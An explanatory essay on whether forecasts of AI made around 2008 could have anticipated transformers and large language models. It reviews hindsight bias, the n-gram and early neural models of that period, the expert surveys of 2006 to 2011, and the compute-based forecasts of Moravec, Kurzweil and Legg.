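# Would Forecasts of AI Made Around 2008 Have Predicted Transformers and Large Language Models?

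## What the question asks and what was known in 2008

Large language models are computer programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People use them to write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Most use the transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. It relates all positions in a text to one another through a mechanism called attention. Large language models reached the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they have dominated work on artificial intelligence (AI) since.

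Transformers and the large language models built on them did not exist in 2008, though several of their ingredients did. That makes 2008 a useful year for testing foresight. If a careful observer could have predicted these models then, forecasts that look ten or fifteen years ahead today deserve some weight, and if no one could have, people who plan around such forecasts should know that.

### Two questions in one

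The first question is whether anyone forecast transformers and large language models. A forecast here is a claim about the future recorded before anyone knew the outcome, so the evidence is in surveys, expert panels, books and public arguments from around 2008. The second question is whether a good forecasting method, applied to the data of 2008, would have given the right answer even if nobody used it then. Answering this requires a backtest, which means running the method on the data available at a past date and comparing its output with what happened.

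The answers may well differ. A lack of correct forecasts could mean only that few people tried, or that they were thinking about robots. A correct forecast could be luck. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a forecaster facing an election with even odds can pick one winner, make every other prediction depend on that guess, and score very well half the time. If enough people made bold guesses about AI in 2008, one of them was likely to do as well by chance. A backtest that succeeds today does not show that anyone in 2008 had grounds to prefer the winning method to its rivals.

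### Hindsight

Anyone who judges the 2008 forecasts today already knows that transformers and large language models were developed. Once people learn an outcome, they rate it as more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* separates three components: people misremember their own predictions, see the outcome as inevitable, and believe they could have foreseen it. Each can occur without the others.

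In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who judged an outcome under hindsight instructions gave it an average probability of 58.85%. When they judged it again under foresight instructions, the average fell to 49.22%. So people can partly correct for hindsight bias when asked, which fits poorly with the view in *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* that the bias is automatic and persists despite warnings. But those participants only had to adjust a probability. A person looking back at AI in 2008 also chooses which trend to extend, from which year, and what counts as a correct forecast, and knowing the outcome can bias each of those choices.

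Using a formal method does not remove the problem. Researchers who test language models as forecasters have studied it closely, because they test the models on past events to avoid waiting years for answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the traveller could not yet grade it. Similarly, a test in 2025 could include a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 only if the answer was no. They propose including only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test. AI forecasts need the same care, because a forecast such as "human-level AI by 2050" can come true early but cannot yet have failed, so a collection of only resolved forecasts could include it now only if it had come true.

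Hindsight can also affect the search for evidence. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to dates before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became famous only with the pandemic. A search for AI papers from before 2009 is similarly likely to rank the papers that later mattered near the top and abandoned lines of work far below.

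The wording of a question can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues examined test questions that other researchers had generated from news reports, and judged (subjectively, as they admit) that over 90% were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. "Will someone invent the transformer by 2017?" has the same problem, so a fair test has to use terms that a person in 2008 could have used.

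*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines the damage from leakage as the average amount by which a backtest understates the error that an otherwise identical forecaster would make without having seen the later data. Researchers can try to estimate this amount for a language model, though *FinForesight* (2026) points out that telling the model to disregard what it knows of the future may not work. People can't unlearn what has happened since 2008, but a careful person can use only figures published by then and run the same method on other technologies, including some that disappointed.

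### Predicting the next word by counting

A language model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next, given the text so far. In 2008 the standard kind was the n-gram model, which uses only the last few words and gets its probabilities from counts. In the simplest useful version, the bigram model, the calculation is a single division:

P(next word | previous word) = (times the pair occurs) ÷ (times the previous word occurs)

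*Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), works through an example of this using 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-advice system in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times, and "want" follows it 827 times, so the model gives "want" a probability of 827 ÷ 2,533, or 0.33, after "i". The same calculation gives "to" a probability of 0.66 after "want", and "eat" a probability of 0.28 after "to". Multiplying the three gives a probability of about 0.06 that "want to eat" follows "i".

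The same counts show the weakness. In those sentences "to" never follows "lunch", so a bigram model based only on the counts would give "lunch to go" a probability of zero. Engineers dealt with this by smoothing, which moves a little probability to unseen combinations, often by falling back on a shorter context. A longer context makes the problem worse, because most long word sequences never occur in any collection of text, however large.

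Researchers compare language models by their perplexity, the geometric average of 1 ÷ P over the words of a text that the model did not train on. A lower perplexity means better predictions. The three words above give a perplexity of about 2.5 (the cube root of 1 ÷ 0.06), so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among two or three words. Real text is much harder to predict, and perplexities in the hundreds were common.

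### The state of the field

In 2008, n-gram models helped speech recognizers choose between phrases that sound alike and helped translation systems produce fluent sentences. Some were very large, and were already called "large language models". *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes models trained at Google on up to 2 trillion tokens (words and other text units), which yielded up to 300 billion n-grams.

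*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) calls this the first era of such models and dates its start to 2005, when Franz Och of Google gave a talk at a workshop on translation. His main slide plotted translation quality against the number of training words. Each doubling of the text brought roughly the same gain, right up to the largest collection, which held well over a trillion words. Saphra and colleagues consider that amount comparable to what modern models train on. One of them attended the talk and remembers colleagues coming out shaken. So the idea that more data reliably improves performance had already been presented to researchers by 2008.

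That is a point in favour of foreseeability, but a limited one. The models of that era ranked candidate sentences inside a larger system and were rarely products themselves. Google's translation system of this type was still a lookup table of phrases when it was retired. Someone who extended Och's curve in 2008 would have forecast better translation, but forecasting a program that converses would have taken a further step.

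A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit computes a number from the numbers in the layer below, using adjustable weights, and training changes the weights slightly after each example to make the right answer more probable. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) applied this method to predicting the next word. Its network represented each word as a list of at most 100 numbers and learned those lists together with the weights. Words with similar roles got similar lists, so training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" also raised the probability the network gave to "A dog was running in a room". An n-gram model cannot do this, because "cat" and "dog" are separate entries in its table.

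The gains were solid but not spectacular. On a collection of about 1.2 million words, the best n-gram model had a perplexity of 312 and the network 252, a difference of about 24%. On some 16 million words of Associated Press news, the n-gram model scored 117 and the network 109. Both of the network's scores came from averaging its predictions with those of a three-word n-gram model. A reader in 2008 could have concluded that n-grams might catch up as text became plentiful, since the network's advantage had shrunk on the larger collection. The reader could also have concluded that the larger network had not finished learning, since it went through the news text only five times and Bengio and colleagues saw no sign that it had begun to overfit, that is, to fit the training text at the expense of new text.

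Training stopped after five passes through the text because they took about three weeks on 40 processors. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The paper's formula gives about 12 million operations per training word, so five passes over 14 million words took roughly 8 × 10^14 operations. If the formula counts only multiply-and-add steps in the forward direction, as it appears to, the usual conventions raise the total about sixfold, to 5 × 10^15.

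Computational demands kept neural language models from wide use for years after 2008. *Auto-Sizing Neural Networks* (2015) still described language models as usually n-gram models, with neural networks as an alternative that researchers had begun to explore. *NN-grams* (2016) reported that neural models had started to outperform n-grams only "in the past few years", and that speech recognizers made little use of them because they took more computation to train and run.

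Two other developments were recent in 2008, and neither had much to do with language. The first was a way to train networks with many layers. According to *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, researchers had until shortly before believed that such networks were too difficult to train, and in practice they often did worse than networks with one or two hidden layers (the layers between input and output). In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) trained one layer, froze it, used its output as the data for the next layer, and adjusted all the layers together at the end. Their network, with three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights, misread 1.25% of a standard set of handwritten digits, against 1.5% for the best ordinary networks without hand-crafting and 1.4% for a rival technique, the support vector machine. The margin was small,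 but the result was important because it showed that a deep network could outperform these methods.

The other development was in hardware. Graphics processors, built to draw images for games, perform many simple calculations at once. In February 2007 NVIDIA (2007) released a public test version of CUDA, a set of tools for writing general software for these chips in C. The company suggested using it for seismic processing, bioscience and financial modelling. Version 1.0 followed in June, and Tim (2007), in *NVIDIA CUDA 1.0 released*, noted improvements to its library of linear algebra routines. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices, so CUDA suited them well. But only someone who already expected AI to be built with neural networks would have seen why that mattered.

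### What happened next

In 2012 AlexNet, a deep network that a team in Toronto had trained on two graphics processors, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin and turned the field towards neural networks. The transformer, which its inventors tested mainly on translation, appeared in 2017. In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights that could perform a new task given a few examples in its input. ChatGPT followed in November 2022.

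### Four tests for a forecast

A forecast can be right about some of this and wrong about the rest, so a single verdict of "right" or "wrong" hides too much. Four separate tests work better: whether the forecast got the date, the capability, the method and the scale of computation right. Suppose that someone had written this in 2008:

> By the end of 2023, members of the public will hold typed conversations with a computer program on any subject. The program will be a recurrent network trained to predict the next word of text from the web. Training it will take a million times the computation that Bengio and colleagues used in 2003.

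A recurrent network reads text one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Betting on this design was reasonable, since Bengio and colleagues had suggested it for further work. The forecast is invented, and finding a real one like it would be remarkable, but it would still be only partly right.

| Test | Forecast | Outcome | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | By the end of 2023 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Pass |
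| Capability | Typed conversation on any subject | That, and programming and mathematics besides | Pass |
| Method | Recurrent network that predicts the next word | Transformer that predicts the next word | Right family, wrong design |
| Scale | About 5 × 10^21 operations | About 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 | Fail, by a factor of about sixty |

In the scale entry, even a factor of a million, which would have sounded extreme in 2008, was far too low. The method entry needs two grades because people in 2008 could describe a neural network that learns by predicting the next word, but not the transformer. Requiring a forecast to give the exact design would repeat the mistake of the Detroit question.

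Passing a test counts for more when the forecast could easily have failed it. "Some time this century" would have passed the date test, and "computers will understand language better" would have passed the capability test, but both were very unlikely to fail. A forecast that makes no claim about method or scale gets no mark on that test, which is different from failing it.

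## What surveys, panels and official studies forecast between 2005 and 2011

The most systematic forecasts of the period came from participants at AI conferences, a panel of senior researchers, and analysts working for the US government. None of them forecast a program that learns to converse by predicting text. Most of the surveys asked for the date of human-level AI, a much larger event, and each worded the question differently.

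### Dates for human-level AI

In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since a summer workshop there launched the field of AI. Participants answered an informal seven-question poll that included "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?" AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI forecasts, reports in *AI@50 Survey* that 41% answered "More than 50 years" and another 41% "Never", so at most 18% expected it by 2056.

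The question set a very high bar. Its wording echoes the proposal for the original workshop, which conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence", as quoted in Moor (2006), *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*. Someone who thought machines would never be conscious could have answered "Never" and still expected them to write good essays. AI Impacts attributes a similar worry to Luke Muehlhauser, who also suspected that many respondents were college students. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, instead described them as a hand-picked group of academic AI researchers. AI Impacts could not establish how many people answered, so the poll is weak evidence of what experts thought.

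In March 2009, Goertzel and colleagues ran a more careful survey of 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and most of the others worked at companies or independent research organisations. All but four were doing AI research. The respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing as human in conversation (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human intelligence. The survey asked for a best estimate and for the years that matched four levels of confidence, from 10% to 90%, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

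The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, polled the participants of its conference on 16 January 2011. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as one that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents were asked to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress and to give the years by which such a machine had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, with "never" as a possible answer.

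| Survey | Milestone | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 | Third-grade problems | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| AGI-09 | Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AGI-09 | Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Oxford, 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |

The answers behind these medians varied widely. In Oxford, the middle half of the dates respondents gave for a 50% chance ran from 2040 to 2080, and the full range was 2030 to 3050. Two respondents implied that human-level machine intelligence was impossible, and three more put the chance of its ever arriving between 50% and 90%.

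Forecasts depended heavily on who was asked. At AI@50, at most 18% of respondents expected machines to match human intelligence within fifty years. More than 200 people registered for the AGI-11 conference, and 60 answered an email survey by James Barrat and Ben Goertzel. Nearly half of those 60 expected AGI before 2030, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*. In 2007 the entrepreneur Bruce Klein asked online when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. Most of the 888 respondents, whom Sandberg and Bostrom describe as mostly AI optimists, chose a date within the next half century. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists a later forecast, a median of 2085 from a 2005 survey by Bainbridge.

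People who think human-level AI is close are more likely to go to a conference about it, and AI Impacts considers the AGI-09 respondents probably "highly selected" for optimism. Sandberg and Bostrom call their own survey an informal poll of a self-selected group, and note that some respondents had attended together and presumably held similar views. They found no significant differences between philosophers, AI researchers and others, but with 35 forms only a very large difference would have shown up.

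The surveys were also not fully independent of one another. Ben Goertzel co-organised both AGI surveys, and Nick Bostrom co-organised the Oxford survey and another poll in 2012 and 2013. Where their medians agree, it may be because the same circle of people answered similar questions several times.

The AGI-09 milestones are easier to compare with events than the Oxford and Dartmouth questions, which concern such complete forms of intelligence that ChatGPT did not settle them. Language models could do most third-grade schoolwork by about the time ChatGPT appeared in 2022, which falls between the median 10% and 50% dates for that milestone. The group did reasonably well on this one, although a forecast with 55 years between its 10% and 90% dates is hard to get wrong. The Turing test is harder to assess because the result depends on the length of the conversation and the skill of the judge.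 When respondents at AGI-09 raised this, the organisers told them to think of a one-hour test, since chatbots might game a five-minute one.

### Which methods the respondents favoured

Two of the surveys asked how the first human-level AI would work. The AGI-09 form offered neural networks (the family of methods to which the transformer belongs), evolutionary learning, probability theory, logic adapted to uncertainty, a large store of knowledge entered by hand, nonlinear dynamics, mathematical theory, and an integrative design that would combine several of these. Goertzel and colleagues found that no specific technique had strong support from more than a few people, with probability theory slightly ahead. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version of the study, reports that a majority favoured the integrative design.

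A large language model is close to the opposite of an integrative design. A single network, trained mainly on one task, does what the respondents expected separate components for logic, knowledge and learning to do. Companies have since connected these models to search engines, calculators and other tools, which gives the integrative answer some support, though the central component is still a single network. On a generous reading, "probability theory" might also deserve credit, because a language model calculates probabilities. In 2009, however, the term probably suggested explicit models of uncertain facts and their causes rather than a network whose weights are hard to interpret.

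The same survey touched on scale indirectly, by asking how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year (a typing error turned this into $1 billion on some forms). The dates moved by only a few years. Several respondents thought the money would slow progress by drawing researchers into administration, or by concentrating effort on one approach, as had happened in Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Many believed that AGI depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were very likely sincere, since the respondents would have gained most from the money. As forecasts about large language models, these views were mostly wrong, because GPT-3 relied on a known design and on far more computation than earlier models. But the survey asked about research budgets, not computation, and it was not obvious in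 2009 what a research group could have bought with the money.

The Oxford survey asked how similar the first human-level machine intelligence would be to the human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, 12 something substantially inspired by it, and 12 something completely artificial. Sandberg and Bostrom could not distinguish this from an even split. Even with hindsight, it is hard to say which answer best describes transformers, because their units derive loosely from an old idea about neurons, but attention and next-word training owe little to biology.

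"Extremely close to biology" meant whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a computer model, and running the model. The institute had held a workshop on this in May 2007 with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap of about 130 pages based on that workshop. The approach is appealing because engineers could reproduce human intelligence without fully understanding it, provided that they copied the parts accurately enough. People at the workshop tended to expect that a model would need to reproduce the firing of individual neurons, and perhaps the state of their membranes and the concentrations of some chemicals.

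The roadmap estimated that, if computing power kept growing at its historical rate, there would be enough to simulate the brain as a network of firing neurons in 2019, and to simulate the more detailed electrical behaviour of its cells in 2033. These dates cover only hardware. An emulation would also need a way to scan a whole human brain and a good enough theory of what its parts do. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) later modelled these requirements together and found a significant chance of success before 2064, if emulation is feasible. The roadmap examined what emulation would require and did not predict that it would be the first method to succeed. Still, this route to human-level AI received detailed study in 2008, while none of the surveys mentioned learning from text.

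Opinion looked different in the 2012–13 poll results published by PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. The 170 respondents could select several approaches, and 39.6% chose artificial neural networks, 37.3% faster hardware, and 35.5% large datasets. Together these three come close to describing how GPT-3 was built, but they were separate items on a long list, and only a minority chose each. Nearly a third (32.5%) selected methods that were still completely unknown. AlexNet won its contest in 2012, which may have influenced the answers, so we can't tell from the poll what people would have said in 2008.

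Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, argued in 2016 that capabilities are easier to forecast over long periods than the technical solutions behind them, because the economic incentives are more strongly tied to the capabilities. For example, it is easier to predict how much computation a dollar will buy in twenty years than which kind of chip will do it. If this is right, missing the transformer was excusable, and it would be a more serious failure to have missed the capability.

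### Senior researchers and government analysts

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including prominent machine-learning researchers such as Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell. AAAI had asked the panel to consider the "nature and timing" of possible successes, up to and beyond human-level abilities.

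The interim report contains no dates or probabilities. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel's members expected great benefits in healthcare, education, transport and science over the coming decades. The members were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and of any large-scale loss of control. Some wanted researchers to define the idea better before dismissing it. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called the field's pace somewhat disappointing.

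The panel was more specific about misuse and social effects than about technology. Its members worried about malicious software that would learn about individuals over a long period and then secretly act against them. They also discussed machines that would appear to care about people without feeling anything, an issue that chatbots have since made practical. The panel made good guesses about these consequences, but it did not say when to expect them or describe the kind of system that would produce them.

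In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, the panel's co-chair, Selman, recalled that the general sentiment in 2008–09 was that AI called for careful study but no urgent action. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers thought that progress was accelerating dramatically, mainly because machine perception had started to work. So a panel of leading researchers had not foreseen how their colleagues would see the field five years later, let alone fifteen years later.

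For the US National Intelligence Council's *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), analysts at SRI Consulting Business Intelligence looked for six technologies that could noticeably strengthen or weaken American power by 2025. They started with 102 candidates and settled on technologies to slow ageing, energy storage, biofuels, clean coal, service robots and the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to the internet).

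AI was not one of the six, but it comes up in the chapter on robots as the main thing holding them back. The analysts thought that truly intelligent robots were unlikely to emerge by 2025, and that robotics would not transform geopolitics without "a massive advance in AI technologies". In "Lost Patience", one of their four possible futures for robots, AI makes major advances by 2025, but too late to keep robot makers interested, and companies put the advances into vehicles and consumer electronics instead. This resembles what happened, in that AI progressed a great deal while capable household robots remained rare. But even in this scenario AI is part of other machines, and the analysts did not consider that people might want to use the software by itself.

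### The marks

| Forecast | Date | Capability | Method | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50 poll, 2006 | Open until 2056 | Too broad to mark | No mark | No mark |
| AGI-09 survey, 2009 | Pass on schoolwork, with a very wide range | Partial pass: conversation and schoolwork | Fail: integrative design | No mark |
| Oxford survey, 2011 | Open: median 2050 | Too broad to mark | No majority view | No mark |
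| AAAI panel, 2009 | No mark | Too vague to mark | No mark | No mark |
| National Intelligence Council, 2008 | Pass on robots | Fail: AI only as a part of other machines | No mark | No mark |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | No mark: dates for hardware only | No mark | No mark: no claim that emulation would come first | No mark: computation to run a brain, not to train a model |

The empty scale column matters most for the argument about foreseeability, because none of these groups estimated how much computation it would take to train a useful system. The AGI-09 survey did best, partly because its milestones included conversation and schoolwork, which language models later proved able to do. It gets only partial credit for capability because the organisers chose the milestones and asked when, not whether, AI would reach them, though respondents could have disagreed by giving very late dates.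 The intelligence study is the clearest failure. Its analysts had to choose among 102 technologies for a fixed year, and their list would have looked impressive in 2025 if it had included AI.

### A habit of predicting 15 to 25 years

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined a database of 95 predictions that gave a date for AI. Both experts and non-experts most often put AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The experts contradicted one another considerably, and Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish their predictions from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed.

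The cluster is suspicious because it moves with the date of the forecast. Someone who said "in twenty years" in 1970 meant 1990, and someone who said it in 2000 meant 2020. If forecasters were getting better evidence about a fixed date, the predicted wait should shrink as the years pass. When the same wait remains popular for decades, it probably reflects what feels reasonable to say, a date soon enough to be interesting but far enough away that the forecaster won't be proved wrong for a while. Armstrong and Sotala also argue on theoretical grounds that we should expect such predictions to be poor.

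A new forecast that resembles the failed ones can still be correct. But the resemblance removes a reason to trust it in advance, because a reader in 2012 could not identify the good predictions by their dates or by the forecasters' expertise.

In 2008, the habitual answer of 15 to 25 years would have given a date between 2023 and 2033. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have repeated it and named a period that began about a month after ChatGPT's release. The same guess had failed before, which is a good reason not to credit a forecast for its date alone, even if many people would now call this one prescient.

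Most of the survey medians are later than the cluster. In 2009, the median date for a 50% chance of passing the Turing test was 31 years away, and in 2011 the one for human-level machine intelligence was 39 years away. Only the third-grade milestone, at 21 years, falls inside the cluster. Armstrong and Sotala's criticism therefore applies less directly to these surveys than to individual forecasters. One reason for the later dates may be that surveys also include people who would never volunteer a prediction in public.

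### Hardly any questions about language

None of the survey questions described above was about what computers would be able to do with text in ten or fifteen years. The closest was the question about the Turing test, but in 2009 most people treated that as a test of general intelligence that happened to use conversation. Several of the AGI-09 respondents thought it harder than Nobel-quality science. They argued that an AI that could already do such science would still have to hide its superior abilities and fake human irrationality and emotion. They had the order backwards, because a program trained on human writing picks up human mannerisms very early.

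On the Oxford form, respondents also listed milestones after which they expected human-level machine intelligence within five years. Of the 24 answers Sandberg and Bostrom printed, ten involved emulating a brain or matching the intelligence of an animal, such as a mouse, dog or monkey. Three involved the Turing test or winning a formal debate. One mentioned the price of conventional computing, along with quantum computers and an AI with the intelligence of a toddler.

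That form did include one question about a language system, IBM's computer Watson, which was to play the best human champions of *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz full of puns and general knowledge, in February 2011. Although the respondents had a strong interest in machine intelligence and were judging an existing system a month before the match, they gave Watson a median chance of only 64.5%. Individual answers ranged from 30% to 90%, and Watson won.

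The closest thing to a forecast of language models came from an anonymous respondent at AGI-09, who said that a machine might pass the third-grade exam before reaching the other milestones "by advances in natural language processing", without being as intelligent as a third-grade child. Goertzel and colleagues reported the comment as one of several reasons why respondents disagreed about the order of the milestones.

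## The case that computing power was enough to forecast the outcome

A few forecasters calculated a date for AI instead of asking people for one. They estimated how much computation a human brain does, worked out when a computer of that power would be affordable, and assumed that capable AI would follow. The approach was attractive because it didn't require knowing how the AI would work. In 2008 researchers disagreed about the right design, but the price of computing had been falling for about a century.

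The best-known forecasts based on computing power come from the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg. All three gave dates in or near the 2020s, while most of the survey medians were 2040 or later. If computing power determines when capable AI arrives, someone in 2008 could have known roughly when to expect it without foreseeing the transformer.

### Moravec's calculation

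When Moravec was working on computer vision in the early 1970s, AI researchers' computers executed about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS). In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that this was hopelessly slow even for simple vision. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. So the dispute over whether AI lacked computing power or ideas was more than thirty years old by 2008.

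Moravec first counted switching operations in the brain and got about 10^12 per second. In the mid-1980s he tried something more careful. He started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function was well known and robot vision programs already did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the steps:

1. The retina reports about a million edges and movements to the brain, roughly ten times a second.
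2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

The fourth step extrapolates boldly from one small piece of tissue, and Moravec changed how he did it. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13, which *The Universal Robot* equates with ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

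He checked his figure for the brain against Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that figure, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply.

Moravec needed the trend in the price of computing to get a date. He wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that a high-end desktop computer ran at about 1,000 MIPS at the end of the 1990s, so reaching 100 million MIPS would take about 17 doublings. He had data on 150 computers since 1900, and found that capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Starting from 1999, 17 doublings would end in 2016 at the fastest of those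 rates, in about 2025 at the middle one, and in 2033 at the slowest. Moravec's own estimate was the 2020s.

The method appeals to people because computers improve so quickly that a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by only three to seven years. Moravec raised his estimate tenfold between his two books, and the date barely changed. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to be powerful enough by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he expected the same of a $1,000 computer by about 2030, because prices had begun to fall faster.

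These dates are all for hardware. Moravec did believe that hardware and machine intelligence were closely linked, and a chapter of his 1998 book, posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, opens by claiming that growing computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines. But *Rise of the Robots* predicts that machines capable of 100 trillion instructions per second will start to rival human intelligence only by 2050, a generation after he expected such machines to be cheap.

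### Kurzweil and Legg

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between its neurons. He assumed 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gave 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's later figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023. The appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, rounds the estimate down to 10^16 and keeps the 2023 date.

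Kurzweil's requirement was 200 times larger, but it led to much the same decade because he expected faster growth. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he wrote that speed per unit of cost had doubled every three years until 1950, then every two years, and was now doubling every year. Going from 1,000 MIPS to 2 × 10^16 calculations per second takes about 24 doublings, which at one a year from 1999 would end in 2023. The agreement between the two forecasts is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a higher requirement and a faster trend happened to cancel out.

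In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) presents this as one case of a general rule that people expect the future to resemble the present because they overlook exponential trends. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he extended such trends to arrive at 2045 for the "Singularity", his term for a profound transformation driven by machine intelligence. He estimated that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, equal to all living human brains combined. In the book, he also predicted that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, which is the claim closest to language models.

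Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, published his forecast on his blog at the end of 2009. Legg (2009), *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years and predicted about 10^18 operations per second by 2020. The prediction was close. The fastest machine in the standard ranking that year reached a little under half that speed, and the first to exceed 10^18 appeared in 2022.

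Legg observed that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could already do about 10^13 operations per second on the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use. That matched Moravec's original estimate for the whole brain, at least ten years before he expected a $10,000 computer to reach it. Legg concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was "whether we can find the right algorithms". More power would still help, because researchers could search for algorithms faster and use less efficient ones.

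Legg's most likely year for "roughly human level AGI" was 2025, his average was 2028, and he put 90% of his probability between 2018 and 2036. In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how he could be so confident when other people with comparable knowledge disagreed. Legg replied that the very few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing had made similar estimates, but admitted that this was quite likely a selection effect. In a 2011 interview he gave more weight to later dates, with a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

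Legg had been predicting 2025 since about 1999. His forecast is more credible than the usual "in twenty years" because he kept the same date as time passed. Moravec's early dates, by contrast, moved later. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble a powerful enough computer in about ten years, and by the end of the decade he was hoping for a supercomputer in about twenty years.

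### Engines and aeroplanes

The forecasts assume that the right method will turn up once the hardware is there. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* offers a reason to expect this by comparing AI with powered flight. In the late nineteenth century, someone could have argued that machines would fly soon after engines became as powerful for their weight as birds' flight muscles. A sceptic would have objected that nobody understood how birds soared or steered.

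A graph of engines from that period shows their power-to-weight ratios rising over the decades and matching those of birds at about the time of the Wright brothers' first flight. The Wrights had insights and tested their designs patiently, but on this account their insights determined who invented the aeroplane, and the engines determined the decade. The equivalent claim about AI is that the transformer determined which researchers succeeded and how, while computing power determined roughly when.

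The essay argues that more power makes a workable design easier to find, because crude and wasteful designs become good enough. Some designs would still fail, as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have even with an engine a hundred times stronger. The brain's complexity is then poor evidence that AI must be difficult, since evolution produces complicated and efficient organs even where something simpler would do. Anyone who objects that brains have a feature networks lack has to show that AI needs that feature and that engineers won't find a way to supply it soon after they have the computing power.

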